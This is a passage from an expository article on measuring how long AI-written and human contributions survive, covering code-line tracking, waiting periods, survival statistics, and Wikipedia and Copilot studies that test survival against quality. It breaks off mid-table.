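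Line-number tracking overstated the number of changed lines by a factor of about 2.4. In a larger sample, 46.9% of the changes it recorded left the line's text unchanged, because the line had only moved or its file had been renamed. Errors of this size can shift estimates of how long agent code lasts compared with human code. Identity tracking missed some real changes, often because the file contained another identical line. For example, if someone deletes one of hundreds of lines that contain only a closing bracket, reverse blame can match it to another. The test covered only files with at most 12 later commits, so the methods may be less accurate on code that people change constantly.

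Some tools track pieces of code smaller than a line. *An Empirical Study of Token-based Micro Commits* (2024) describes cregit, which splits each line into tokens (names, numbers and symbols) and runs blame on them. If a programmer changes "timeout = 30" to "timeout = 60", line tracking records that the line changed, while token tracking shows that only the number did. Rahman and colleagues cite a comparison in which token-level blame found the commit that introduced a token in 94.5% to 99.2% of cases, compared with 75% to 91% for line-level blame. Token tracking seems especially useful for judging an AI's suggestion because it would show when the model chose the right setting but the wrong value.

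### Lines, blocks, files and pull requests

Even with a history for each line, researchers still have to choose what to count. Rahman and colleagues compare single lines with *hunks*, which are blocks of consecutive added lines. They count a hunk as changed when any line in it changes. In their earlier study, they also counted a file as changed when any later commit modified it, even if the commit didn't change the pull request's own lines.

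Larger units therefore look less durable. If each line had an independent 5% chance of changing, a ten-line block would have only about a 60% chance of staying wholly unchanged. (Neighbouring lines tend to change together, so the real figure would be higher.)

The size of pull requests also affects the average retention rate. Suppose one pull request adds 1,000 lines and 950 survive, while nine small ones add 10 lines each and 5 of each survive. Across all the lines, the retention rate is 995/1,090, or 91%. If each pull request counts equally, the average is 54.5%. The first figure measures how much of the code remains, but it mostly reflects the one large pull request. A developer training a model probably wants something closer to the second, because each pull request is one attempt at a task.

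The tracked unit could also reasonably match what the person originally approved, such as a two-line completion or a whole pull request. A developer can then see how often the first judgment was wrong.

### When changed work still counts as kept

A rule that treats any change as a loss is easy to apply, but it counts work that people kept and improved as lost. An alternative is to allow some change. Research on GitHub Copilot counts a completion as mostly unchanged if its edit distance from the accepted text is under 33% of the length. Edit distance is the smallest number of characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into the other. A 60-character completion could therefore have 19 changed characters and still count as mostly unchanged.

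In their earlier study, Rahman and colleagues applied a similar rule to blocks and files. They counted a block as substantially modified only once the share of its added lines that had changed reached a threshold, and they tried thresholds of 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. If someone has changed three lines of an eight-line block (37.5%), the block counts as modified under the 25% threshold and as kept under the other three.

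These thresholds measure the amount of change but not its importance. Giving a variable a longer name can change a third of a short completion without affecting what the code does. Replacing "<" with "<=" changes one character and may fix a serious bug.

Another approach ignores certain kinds of change. Rahman and colleagues do this with a syntax tree, a diagram of how the parts of a program fit together, in which names and values are the leaves. Under their structural definition, an edit counts only if it changes the shape of the tree, as adding a condition to a function does. Renaming a variable or reformatting a line doesn't count. The automatic rule matched 93.7% of the labels that a researcher assigned by hand to 383 changes.

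Whether every change counts as the end of a line's survival makes a large difference when a project tidies its code. In one project, a code-style commit was the first change to 128 lines that the AI agent Devin had written. If every change counts, none of those lines survived the commit, but only 17 of the changes were structural. Across the whole study, 18.8% of changes to the content of lines altered only whitespace.

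The structural definition can also miss real corrections. In Rahman and colleagues' example, a programmer changes a price multiplier from 0.9 to 0.8. The shape of the tree stays the same, so the change does not count, although every customer now pays a different price. A safer measure for judging an AI's work would ignore formatting and consistent renaming but still count changes to values.

Measurements of durable acceptance should probably exclude *vendored* code, which is other people's code copied into a project, and generated code, which a tool writes automatically. When a project updates or regenerates a file of either kind, every line may change at once, whatever its quality. Rahman and colleagues identified 205,180 such lines among the 854,139 they started with, mainly from folder names such as "vendor" and "dist". Most came from a single file. With those lines included, people had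 modified 46.5% of the human-written code by the end of the study. After the researchers removed them, along with 4,102 more generated lines caught by a second rule, the figure was 25.0%.

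## Choosing a waiting period and counting work still in place

Once a program can follow a contribution through later edits, someone has to decide when to check whether it is still there. Waiting periods range from 30 seconds to several months, partly because people are looking for different kinds of fault. Many contributions will be too recent to have completed the waiting period, and some will have had far more readers than others.

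### Waiting periods in use

Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022), in *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, checked whether Copilot's completions were still in the file after 30, 120, 300 and 600 seconds. They tried several periods because it was not clear how long to wait. They mainly wanted to catch completions that programmers accept and then delete, which waste time in both reading and deleting. They also expected that a completion would eventually become just part of the code, and nobody would connect later changes to it with Copilot.

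Programmers often don't keep the suggestions they accept. Ansible Lightspeed suggests code for Ansible, a tool that automates the setup of computers. *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (2024) reports that users accepted 65.9% of its suggestions but later deleted or heavily edited about a quarter of those, leaving 49.1% of all suggestions still counted as accepted.

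The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, often waits 24 or 48 hours to see whether an edit is reverted. Its page *Research:Productive edit* defines a productive edit as a change to an article that no other editor quickly reverts. On the English Wikipedia, most reverts come within minutes of the edit and nearly all within 24 to 48 hours. Wikimedia chose 24 hours for evaluating Automoderator, a tool that reverts vandalism automatically, and 48 hours for measuring how often editors revert newcomers. One of its dashboards has no time limit, but Wikimedia expects this to make little difference, especially on larger wikis. All of this concerns only reverts, and an editor can rewrite a misleading paragraph six months later without reverting anything.

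GitClear, a company that analyses software projects, counts a line of code as "churn" if someone reverts or updates it within two weeks. Academic studies often wait longer. Rahman and colleagues list one that looked for follow-up fixes within 30 days and another that counted follow-up commits for 90 days. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked code from May 2025 to May 2026 and reported results at 10, 30, 90 and 180 days after the merge.

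| Waiting period | Used for | What it can catch | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds to 10 minutes | Code completions | Suggestions that the programmer rejects on a second look | Faults that appear in review or in use |
| 24 to 48 hours | Wikipedia edits | Vandalism and obvious errors | Errors on pages that few editors visit |
| Two weeks | Code churn | Mistakes that the team finds in its next round of work | Faults that only some users trigger |
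| 30 to 180 days | Merged code | Bugs that users report, and code that is hard to extend | Faults that need rare conditions |

Companies do not always publish their waiting periods. Heule and Katz do not give the intervals for Cursor's Keep Rate, and GitHub gives no period for its count of retained characters. Without these periods, outsiders can't compare either figure with anyone else's.

### What a longer wait adds

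Two weeks is too short to see most of the changes people make to merged code. In *Will It Survive?*, people had changed 9.6% of human-written lines within 14 days of the merge and 34.5% by the end of the study, which followed every line for at least five months. These percentages give each pull request equal weight. Half of the lines that changed did so after about day 40.

But many of those changes were unrelated to faults. After correcting for labelling errors, Rahman and colleagues estimate that only about one in four of the commits that changed the code fixed a fault. Xia and Miller found that fixes accumulate fastest in the first few weeks, so the later months probably add some fixes and a great deal of ordinary change.

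An invented example shows how this affects the verdicts. A team merges 100 functions, of which 10 are faulty:

| | After two weeks | After 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty functions removed | 4 | 9 |
| Sound functions removed | 2 | 27 |
| Share of removed functions that were faulty | 67% | 25% |
| Share of kept functions that are faulty | 6.4% | 1.6% |

Waiting longer makes a function's survival stronger evidence that it is sound, but makes its removal weaker evidence that it was faulty. A developer could therefore use a short period for counting removals against the AI and a long one for counting survival in its favour. The developer would still have to wait six months for the favourable results.

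### Contributions that are too recent to judge

When observation ends, some contributions will still be in place with part of their waiting period left. These contributions are *right-censored*, meaning the observer knows how long they have lasted so far but not how much longer they will last.

In an example with ten contributions and a waiting period of 90 days, people remove three, on days 3, 10 and 30. Five last to day 90. The other two are censored, meaning that they were still in place when last observed, on day 14. If the censored contributions count as kept, the retention rate is 7/10, or 70%. If they are left out, it is 5/8, or 62.5%. Neither is a good estimate, because counting them as kept assumes that nobody would have removed them after day 14, while leaving them out ignores that they lasted two weeks.

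The standard solution is the *Kaplan-Meier estimate*:

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

There is one factor for each day up to t on which someone removed a contribution. In each factor, d is the number of contributions removed that day and n is the number still in place and under observation just before.

| Day | In place and under observation | Removed | Factor | Estimated share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
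| 3 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 90% |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 8/9 | 80% |
| 30 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 66.7% |

The two censored contributions count in the first two rows, when the observer could still see them, and drop out before the third. This is equivalent to assuming that they would have survived after day 14 at the same rate as the six that remained. A graph of the last column against time is a *survival curve*, which starts at 100% and steps down at each removal.

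The method assumes that contributions stop being tracked for reasons unrelated to their quality. That is reasonable if tracking of the two contributions stopped because the study ended 14 days after they were merged, but it would be wrong if the team had abandoned the project because the code was bad.

A developer who prefers a plain percentage can count only contributions merged at least 90 days ago. The count must exclude all newer contributions, even those that people have already removed. Including those removals would make the percentage too low, because newer contributions that will last 90 days can't be counted as successes yet.

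The median survival time often can't be calculated. In Rahman and colleagues' data, people changed fewer than half of the lines in every group, so no group had a median. An alternative is the *restricted mean survival time*, the average number of days a contribution lasts within a fixed period. It equals the area under the survival curve over that period. In the example, this is 3 × 1 + 7 × 0.9 + 20 × 0.8 + 60 × 0.667, or about 65 of a possible 90 days.

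### Hazard ratios

To compare two groups, such as AI code and human code, researchers often use a *Cox model*. It describes the *hazard*, which is the rate at which people change the lines that are still in place:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(βx)

Here x is 1 for an AI line and 0 for a human line, h₀(t) is the hazard for human lines t days after the merge, and exp(β) is the hazard ratio. The hazard can rise and fall over time, but the model requires the ratio between the groups to stay the same.

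Estimating the hazard ratio does not require knowing h₀. Suppose 60 human lines and 40 AI lines are still in place when someone changes one line. If the ratio is 1, the chance that the changed line is an AI line is 40%. If the ratio is 0.5, each AI line counts half as much, so the chance is 20/(20 + 60), or 25%. A program repeats this calculation for every change and finds the ratio that best fits the lines people changed. Censored lines count as in place until they leave observation.

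In an example from Rahman and colleagues, a hazard ratio of 0.8 means that if people change 1 in 1,000 of the remaining human lines on a given day, they change 0.8 in 1,000 of the remaining AI lines. If those rates held for 90 days, 91.4% of the human lines and 93.1% of the AI lines would survive. A 20% lower hazard can therefore mean a difference of less than two percentage points in retention, so it helps to report both.

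The assumption of a constant ratio often fails. In *Will It Survive?*, the overall ratio for agent code was 0.83, but it was 1.01 in the first 14 days, 0.85 from then to day 90, and 0.65 afterwards. Researchers who stopped at two weeks would have seen no difference. They can avoid this problem by calculating a separate ratio for each period, provided they choose the periods before seeing the results. After seeing the curves, Rahman and colleagues looked at the first week alone, when Devin's code seemed to change much sooner than human code (a ratio of 1.72). They then split the projects in half at random, chose the period on one half and tested it on the other. The effect did not reappear in any of five such splits.

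### Different reasons for removal

A line may disappear because someone fixes a bug, builds a new feature or deletes the whole project. These are *competing risks*, because a line removed for one reason can no longer be removed for another. They matter in practice, since 27.8% of the changes Rahman and colleagues recorded to human-written lines were deletions of the entire file.

Imagine that a team adds 100 lines, drops a feature on day 30 and deletes 40 of them with it. On day 60, bug fixes change 6 of the remaining 60. There are two ways to state the bug-fix rate:

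- The *cumulative incidence* is 6/100, or 6%. This is the share of all the lines that bug fixes actually changed.
- A Kaplan-Meier calculation that treats the 40 deleted lines as censored gives 6/60, or 10%. This estimates what would have happened if the team had kept the feature, assuming that the deleted lines were as buggy as the rest.

The 6% is the better guide to how much repair work to expect. The 10% is probably a better measure of code quality, because dropping a feature hides its faults without fixing them.

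Xia and Miller analysed the data both ways, using Fine-Gray regression, which compares groups by cumulative incidence, and Cox models of the rate at which people corrected the lines still in place. Both showed more corrective changes to agent code than to human code. A single retention rate would have hidden this difference, because the overall rate of change did not differ significantly between the two.

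The analysis depends on accurate labels for why code was changed. The code-style commit that reformatted 128 of Devin's lines had a message beginning with "fix:", so keyword rules counted it as a bug fix. Rahman and colleagues found that keyword rules agreed with human labels at 0.38, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Language models reached about 0.7, roughly the same as the agreement between two people.

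### Correcting for exposure

Work in a busy project meets more people who might change it. Suppose that people change 40% of all lines within 90 days in a busy project and 10% in a quiet one, no matter who wrote them. If the AI writes mostly for the busy project, its code will look worse:

| | Lines in busy project | Lines in quiet project | Lines changed in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 80 | 20 | 32 + 2 = 34 of 100 |
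| Human | 20 | 80 | 8 + 8 = 16 of 100 |

AI lines appear to change more than twice as often, although there is no difference within either project. AI code is unevenly spread across real projects too. Rahman and colleagues found Devin's code in only 31 of their 215 projects, and those 31 had a median of 9 contributors, against 4 for the rest.

A Cox model can avoid this through *stratification*, which gives each project its own h₀(t) and compares lines only with others from the same project. However, projects with only one kind of code then no longer contribute to the comparison.

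Exposure also varies within a project. *Will It Survive?* found that lines changed sooner in recently edited files. Assuming the logarithms are natural, its estimate implies that a line in a file with 19 changes in the previous three months had about twice the hazard of being changed as a line in a file with none. On Wikipedia, chance also affects how quickly vandalism is reverted. Wikimedia notes that an editor may happen to open a page just after someone vandalises it and revert the damage in seconds, while on a smaller wiki it may remain for hours until someone checks recent changes.

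Another correction is to count removals per opportunity. If editors remove 4 of the AI's sentences over 400 later edits and 2 of a person's sentences over 50, the rates are 1% and 4% per edit, although the AI lost more sentences. A regression can make this correction by including the logarithm of the number of opportunities as a fixed term, called an *offset*. Xia and Miller use an offset to compare security warnings per changed line, and the same method would work for removals per later edit. A developer could also require a minimum number of later edits by other people, such as five, before counting a contribution as kept.

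Finally, the groups may come from different times. Agent code tends to be newer, so its later months of survival fall in a different part of a project's life. Xia and Miller repeated their comparison using only months when both kinds of code were common, and the gaps in survival stayed about the same.

### One large change and many small ones

In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman and colleagues imagine a project with 100 human pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines, which someone reformats a week later. The other 99 add 10 lines each, and nobody changes them. So 10,000 of the 10,990 lines have changed, or 91%, but only 1% of the pull requests have. If each line is weighted by one divided by the number of lines in its pull request, the weighted share of changed lines is also 1%.

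Something close to this happened in Rahman and colleagues' real data, where a single pull request of 36,537 lines made up 41.7% of everything Devin had added, and people changed few of its lines. They calculated Devin's hazard ratio against human code in three ways, each valid for a different question. The ratio was 0.90 when they counted each line once, 1.19 when they counted each pull request once, and 1.56 when they counted each block of consecutive lines once.

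The same pull request shows how a longer waiting period can change the sample. When the researchers required at least eight months of observation, 142 of Devin's 412 pull requests were too recent to include, including the huge one, and the ratio per line rose from 0.90 to 1.70. When they followed the remaining pull requests for only five months, the ratio was almost the same, at 1.72. So almost all of the rise came from the change in the sample rather than the longer wait.

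### Why a million lines may be weak evidence

If one commit reformats a 1,000-line file, all 1,000 lines change because of one person's decision. A standard analysis treats them as 1,000 separate pieces of evidence, so it greatly overstates how certain the result is.

*Clustered standard errors* correct for this by letting lines from the same project vary together. They usually leave the estimate unchanged but widen the uncertainty around it. For Devin's code, the standard error of the logarithm of the hazard ratio was 0.008 when Rahman and colleagues treated lines as independent and 0.38 when they clustered by project. Without clustering, the 95% confidence interval for the hazard ratio was 0.88–0.91, which looks like a firm finding that Devin's code lasts longer. With clustering, it was 0.43–1.89, which is compatible with a large difference in either direction. Because standard errors shrink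 with the square root of the sample size, the roughly 466,000 lines in this comparison carried about as much information as 200 independent ones.

Clustering standard errors by project can change a study's conclusion. Rahman and colleagues made 22 comparisons of Devin's code with human code across projects. When they treated lines as independent, Devin's code changed significantly sooner in 15 of the comparisons. When they clustered standard errors by project, it did so in only 3, no more than they got by shuffling the labels at random.

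Clustering by pull request is not enough, because one commit can change lines from several pull requests. When there are few projects, even clustered errors can be unreliable. Researchers may then use a *cluster bootstrap*, in which they draw whole projects at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculate the ratio hundreds of times to see how much it varies. But no method makes up for having too few projects. With 31 projects containing both Devin's code and human code, Rahman and colleagues could reliably detect only about a threefold difference.

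### Fixing the choices in advance

With this many reasonable options, someone who tries several and reports the most striking result can easily mislead themselves. A developer can guard against this by writing down the following before looking at any results:

1. **The unit and its weight.** Choose what counts as one contribution and give each one equal weight.
2. **The waiting period.** Use older records to see when people usually remove faulty work, then choose a period that catches most of it and still leaves time to act on the verdict. Add one shorter and one longer period as checks.
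3. **The treatment of recent work.** Set the last day of observation and use the Kaplan-Meier estimate for contributions that have not completed the waiting period.
4. **The reasons that count against a contribution.** Decide how to treat bug fixes, new features and deleted projects, and test the labelling method on a sample that people have labelled by hand.
5. **The exposure required.** Set a minimum number of later edits by other people, and compare contributions within the same project.
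6. **The uncertainty.** Cluster the errors by project, and work out the smallest difference that the available projects could reveal.
7. **The alternatives to report.** List the other defensible choices, run them all and publish every result. Rahman and colleagues did this with 88 combinations.

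## Checking survival against quality: Wikipedia

How long work lasts is useful feedback only if the work people keep tends to be better than the work they remove. Wikipedia is a good place to check this because volunteers have separately graded many of its articles. The evidence mostly supports a link between survival and quality, but people also remove a lot of good work and have left some hoax articles up for years.

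### Predicting an edit's fate from its author's record

Adler and de Alfaro gave each Wikipedia author a reputation that rose when later editors kept the author's changes and fell when they undid them. Newcomers started near zero, since anyone could otherwise escape a bad record by registering under a new name. The penalty for undone work was large, so that authors could not build a reputation on some articles and keep it while damaging others.

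They then tested whether an author's reputation at the time of an edit predicted how long the edit would last. Reputation depended only on what happened before the edit, and the edit's survival only on what happened after it, so a correlation between the two was not guaranteed. They tuned the system on the Italian Wikipedia and checked it on the French one, which had 4.8 million revisions. They counted an author's reputation as low if it was in the bottom fifth of a logarithmic scale. They counted an edit as short-lived if the next few editors undid nearly all of it, and new text as short-lived if, on average, at most a fifth of it survived each later version.

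*Precision* is the share of low-reputation authors' work that proved short-lived. *Recall* is the share of all short-lived work that came from low-reputation authors. Both give more weight to larger changes.

| | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| French, edits | 23.9% | 32.2% |
| French, new text | 5.9% | 37.8% |
| Italian, edits | 14.2% | 19.4% |
| Italian, new text | 3.9% | 38.7% |

On the French Wikipedia, edits by low-reputation authors were 4.2 times as likely as average to be short-lived. But about three-quarters of their edits were not short-lived, partly because many of these authors were capable newcomers who had not yet built a reputation. Blocking all edits by low-reputation authors would have stopped about three other edits for every short-lived one.

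A much simpler score, the number of edits an author had made, did almost as well, with a precision of 21.6% and a recall of 28.3% for French edits. Adler and de Alfaro suspect that authors whose work others keep undoing tend to leave or start again under a new name, so authors with many edits are mostly people whose work lasts. They still preferred a score based on survival, because authors who knew they were being scored by edit count could make many needless edits.

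### What volunteers thought of the short-lived work

The test above used past survival to predict future survival, without any separate measure of quality. An author whose opinions annoy other editors could have a long record of undone edits, however accurate they were. Adler and de Alfaro therefore asked seven volunteers to rate 680 revisions from the Italian Wikipedia as good, neutral or bad. Their ratings of the short-lived work were as follows:

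| Short-lived work | Author's reputation | Rated bad | Rated good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits | Low | 66% | 19% |
| Edits | Normal or high | 16% | 68% |
| New text | Low | 74% | 13% |
| New text | Normal or high | 14% | 85% |

(Elsewhere Adler and de Alfaro give 75% and under 9.2% for the share of short-lived edits rated bad, but the pattern is the same.)

When editors quickly undid the work of an established author, the work was usually good. Adler and de Alfaro suggest several reasons. Articles on current events go out of date within days, editors remove maintenance notices once someone has fixed the problem, and the researchers' program counted text moved to another article as deleted. A quick removal is therefore weak evidence of a fault unless the author also has a poor record.

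The sample was small, and the volunteers often disagreed with each other. Adler and de Alfaro also had no data on bad work that lasted, because they assumed that other editors would soon undo anything truly poor.

### Article grades

Halfaker and colleagues checked their measure, the number of revisions that an editor's words survive, against the grades that Wikipedia's volunteers give to articles. Over six months, an article's grade rose by an extra tenth of a step if the average word persistence of its active editors was one standard deviation higher. This estimate accounts for the number of words added and how the editors divided the work. The increase is notable because in 90% of cases the grade did not rise at all.

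The grades are an imperfect measure of quality. In late 2007 only about a quarter of articles had one, and volunteers rarely updated them. *Interpolating Quality Dynamics in Wikipedia and Demonstrating the Keilana Effect* (2017) describes Wikipedians' assessments as unpredictable. Graders also belong to the same community as the editors who decide what stays, so the two groups may share blind spots. Biancani (2014), in *Measuring the Quality of Edits to Wikipedia*, used outside raters hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk to validate an automated measure of edit quality.

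Wöhner and Peters (2009), in *Assessing the Quality of Wikipedia Articles with Lifecycle Based Metrics*, studied whole articles in the German Wikipedia. For each month, they measured an article's *persistent contribution*, which is the number of words that differed between its versions at the end of that month and the end of the previous one. The rest of the month's editing, such as vandalism repaired the same day, cancelled out by the end of the month and was the *transient contribution*.

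They drew two samples of 200 articles. Half the articles in each had earned Wikipedia's "Good" or "Featured" label, and the other half were candidates for deletion. To keep the attention that a nomination brings from affecting the results, they ignored everything from the month of the nomination onwards. They chose a cut-off for each measure on half of each sample and tested it on the rest:

| Measure | Articles classified correctly | Poor articles mistaken for good ones |
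|---|---|---|
| Largest persistent contribution in a month | 87% | 3% |
| Largest number of editors in a month | 86% | 8% |
| Length of the article | 82% | 13% |
| Total transient contribution | 72% | 33% |

Lasting changes were a better sign of article quality than short-lived ones. But measuring lasting text correctly classified only about ten more of the 200 test articles than measuring article length did, and counting editors worked nearly as well as measuring lasting text. The measure is the amount of text that lasted, not the share, so it may mainly identify articles that many people have worked hard on. The test was also fairly easy, since it compared some of Wikipedia's best articles with ones that might be deleted.

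Wöhner and Peters also found that in the high-quality articles, the transient contribution eventually overtook the persistent one. They think editors accept fewer new contributions as an article improves. If so, a decent new paragraph is less likely to last in an excellent article than in a mediocre one. Comparing two writers by survival alone would then penalise the one who worked on the better articles.

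### Whose words an edit removes

Halfaker and colleagues also studied what makes editors revert an edit, using about 1.4 million revisions by registered users of the English Wikipedia. They fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of a revert with the others held constant. The table shows their main coefficients, converted to the change in odds when a factor rises by one standard deviation. "Recent" edits are an editor's last 20.

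| Factor | All edits | Edits by people who started over 90 days earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Share of recent edits reverted for reasons other than vandalism | +37% | +32% |
| Number of active editors whose words the edit removes | +26% | +28% |
| Share of recent edits reverted as vandalism | +24% | +14% |
| How long the removed words had lasted | +18% | +14% |
| How long the editor's own recent words lasted | −17% | −15% |
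| Number of earlier editing sessions | −22% | −15% |

As in Adler and de Alfaro's test, an editor's record predicted what would happen to their next edit. Editors were also more likely to revert edits that removed words that had survived many revisions. Halfaker and colleagues see this as further evidence that persistence measures quality, since editors should defend good text. But editors might also revert these edits if they were simply wary of changes to old text.

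The finding about active editors is harder to reconcile with the idea that survival measures quality. Halfaker and colleagues counted people as active on an article if they had edited it or its discussion page in the previous two weeks. The more active editors lost words to an edit, the more likely it was to be reverted, with the probability reaching about 50% at the top of the range. Larger deletions affect more people, but that did not fully explain the effect. It was also the only factor that kept its full strength in every subset of the data the researchers tried, and it applied equally to experienced editors with good records.

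Wikipedia discourages people from treating text as their own, and Halfaker and colleagues conclude that editors seem to defend their own contributions inappropriately. That conclusion goes slightly beyond the data, because nobody judged whether the reverted edits were improvements. People active on an article are also the most likely to notice a bad deletion, which may explain some of the effect. Either way, a sentence lasts longer when its author is still around to defend it, regardless of its quality. An AI system that adds a sentence and never returns to the article would not have this protection.

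An author's standing also goes with how long a sentence stays unchanged. Zhang (2025), in *Decoding revision mechanisms in Wikipedia*, followed 76,525 sentences in 537 English articles related to climate change. Zhang fitted a survival model to each article, allowing some sentences to be more prone to revision than others, and then combined the results. The hazard ratios below compare how soon someone revised a sentence again, depending on who had last edited it:

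| Last editor of the sentence | Hazard ratio against an ordinary registered editor |
|---|---|
| Unregistered | 1.65 |
| Blocked by the time Zhang collected the data | 1.32 |
| Bot | 1.15 |
| Administrator or other special role | 0.94 |

Unregistered people may write worse sentences, or other editors may trust them less. Zhang's data can't separate these explanations, because the study recorded revisions but had no independent measure of quality. The results also varied considerably between articles.

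Each earlier revision of a sentence lowered its hazard by about 2%. If that effect accumulates, a sentence revised 20 times has a hazard about 35% lower than a new one. Repeated editing may have improved the sentence, or people may have tired of arguing about it.

Some of the revisions came from people returning to their own sentences. The last person to edit a sentence was about three times as likely as someone new to it to make the next change.

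### Experience and the effect of reverts on newcomers

If survival measured skill, editors' work would last longer as they learned. Halfaker and colleagues found that an editor's chance of being reverted falls with time on Wikipedia, but mainly because editors who are often reverted stop editing. Among those who lasted at least a year, the chance hardly changed from the first weeks to the last. It rose slightly with experience among those who stayed at least three months, perhaps because they grew bolder. Frequently citing Wikipedia's policies did not clearly lower the chance either.

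In the regression, people with more earlier sessions had lower odds of a revert, but this advantage faded when the researchers accounted for how many sessions each person would eventually complete. Long-serving editors can therefore have better survival figures than newcomers even if no individual has improved. A developer who follows an AI tool only in the projects that continue to use it could likewise mistake better survival figures for improvement in the tool.

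*Don't Bite the Newbies* (Halfaker, Kittur and Riedl, 2011) studied how reverts affect the people whose edits are undone. It compared 200,000 edits that someone else had reverted, excluding vandalism, with 200,000 that nobody had reverted, each from a different person. In the following week, people who had been reverted edited less than before, while the others edited more. A revert also roughly halved the odds that a person would still be editing eight weeks later.

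After being reverted, editors with more than a year's experience returned to the comparison group's level of activity within two weeks, but those with less than a month's experience took over four weeks. A revert by an experienced editor did more to drive people away than one by a beginner.

Among the people who stayed, the chance of another revert then fell by about 4 percentage points, from about 11%. They may have learned something, but they also became more cautious, making smaller changes than the comparison group and removing less of the established text. Part of the improvement may also be chance, since people are more likely to have an edit reverted during an unusually bad week. In the weeks that followed, their chance of a revert slowly rose again at about the same rate as everyone else's, which fits the earlier finding that experience brings little lasting improvement.

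Halfaker, Kittur and Riedl consider the overall effect of reverts positive. They multiplied the number of words each person added per day by the number of revisions those words survived. The result rose more among people who had been reverted than among those who had not, even counting the people who left. But this calculation again uses survival as the measure of quality, so people score higher for making safer edits.

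Reverts also affect who is left to judge later contributions. If people leave when others undo their work, those who remain are disproportionately people whose work the community already liked. They may agree about what should stay partly because the others have left.

### Hoaxes that lasted

Hoax articles should be an easy test of survival as a sign of quality, because no informed editor would want to keep them. In *Disinformation on the Web*, Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016) studied 21,218 articles that editors had deleted from the English Wikipedia as hoaxes. One, about a fictitious war called the "Bicholim conflict", had kept its "good article" label for about five years.

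Trusted editors patrol new articles and check whether they look genuine. Kumar and colleagues measured survival from that check until someone flagged the article as a hoax:

| Time since the check | Hoaxes already flagged |
|---|---|
| One hour | 90% |
| One day | 92% |
| One week | 94% |
| One month | 96% |
| One year | About 99% |

Of the few hoaxes that survived the first day, half lasted at least another month and 18% at least another year. If every genuine article stays up, surviving the first day divides the odds that a new article is a hoax by about 12. Surviving the following year divides them by only another 5 or 6, so most of the evidence comes from the initial check.

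These figures are also too favourable, because they include only the hoaxes that someone found. A hoax-detection program that Kumar and colleagues ran on Wikipedia flagged an article about an imaginary popcorn entrepreneur that had been there for almost seven years.

Some of the surviving hoaxes had plenty of readers. Among the 1,175 that lasted at least a week, the median hoax got 3 views a day, compared with 3.5 for genuine articles created on the same days. But 375 hoaxes had more than 1,000 views in total, and 24 had more than 10,000. Hoaxes with more daily traffic tended to be found sooner, though the correlation was weak (−0.23).

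Kumar and colleagues showed people pairs of Wikipedia articles, one genuine and one a hoax, and asked them to pick the hoax without searching the web. They were right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People tended to suspect short articles with few links, and the hoaxes they found hardest were typically about 2.7 times as long as the easiest. A program that also used the author's history and mentions of the subject in other articles was right 86% of the time on the same pairs.

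Language models can easily produce long, well-formatted articles with plenty of links, so readers who rely on appearance could leave a false AI-written article alone for the same reasons they trusted the hoaxes. Kumar and colleagues warn that a hoax may last because its author was skilful, or simply because a patroller was careless and few people read it afterwards.

### One edit and the average over many

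Whether a single edit survives or is removed is weak evidence of its quality unless we know how that happened. Survival is stronger evidence if several unconnected editors have since worked on the same paragraph and checked the edit's source. A revert is stronger evidence if the editor explained what was wrong. Without such details, a reverted edit is worth checking again, and a surviving one should not be assumed true.

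Averaging over many edits removes much of the luck but leaves any bias in place. Suppose that two writers each make 1,000 edits. Writer A makes 50 faulty edits and writer B makes 100, and other editors revert 80% of the faulty ones. They also revert some sound edits:

| | Writer A | Writer B |
|---|---|---|
| Reverts if editors undo 5% of both writers' sound edits | 88 | 125 |
| Reverts if editors undo 10% of A's sound edits and 5% of B's | 135 | 125 |

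In the first row, more than a third of B's reverted edits and over half of A's were sound, so a single revert is poor evidence that an edit was bad. The totals still correctly rank A as the better writer. In the second row, A works on articles with protective authors, and the totals wrongly rank B above A. Another 10,000 edits under the same conditions would make that wrong ranking look more certain.

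The Wikipedia evidence therefore supports using average survival to compare writers who work on similar articles and have similar standing with other editors, but not using raw survival to rank an AI system against human editors. The AI's edits might come from a new account or one labelled as a bot, and its score would then partly measure how editors treat such accounts. A fairer comparison would assign similar edits to similar accounts at random, or have people rate a sample of both kept and removed edits without knowing who wrote them.

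## Checking retention against developers' judgments: Copilot and Cursor

A company that makes a coding tool can ask programmers what they think of it and give different versions to randomly chosen users. Wikipedia researchers could rarely do either. In 2022 GitHub asked Copilot's users how productive they felt, and found that their answers were almost unrelated to how much of the accepted code they kept. Both GitHub and Cursor have since used retention to compare versions of their products. The survey result does not count strongly against this use, because the survey compared people, while the later tests compared products.

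### The 2022 survey

Ziegler and colleagues emailed 17,420 people using a free preview of Copilot. Respondents rated their agreement with 12 statements on a scale from 1 to 5. One statement was "I am more productive when using GitHub Copilot", and others concerned frustration, the quality of their code and time spent searching for information. The researchers averaged each person's answers into a productivity score.

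The researchers received 2,631 responses and could match 2,047 of them to four weeks of usage records. The correlation with acceptance rate covers only 1,780 people, probably because some skipped the rating questions and a few others got no suggestions from Copilot.

Over the four weeks, Copilot showed the average person 1,872 suggestions, and that person accepted 504, or 27%. GitHub's software then checked whether each accepted suggestion was still there. These are the averages of individual users' rates, with "mostly unchanged" allowing edits to just under a third of the text:

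| Time after acceptance | Exactly unchanged | Mostly unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 64% | 86% |
| 2 minutes | 56% | 80% |
| 5 minutes | 51% | 77% |
| 10 minutes | 46% | 76% |

Within ten minutes, people had deleted or heavily edited about 24% of what they had accepted, more than half of it in the first 30 seconds.

The researchers then correlated each measure with the productivity score. They calculated persistence both as a share of all the suggestions Copilot showed and as a share of those the person accepted:

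| Measure | Correlation, as a share of suggestions shown | Correlation, as a share of suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 0.24 | – |
| Unchanged after 30 seconds | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Unchanged after 2 minutes | 0.21 | 0.04 |
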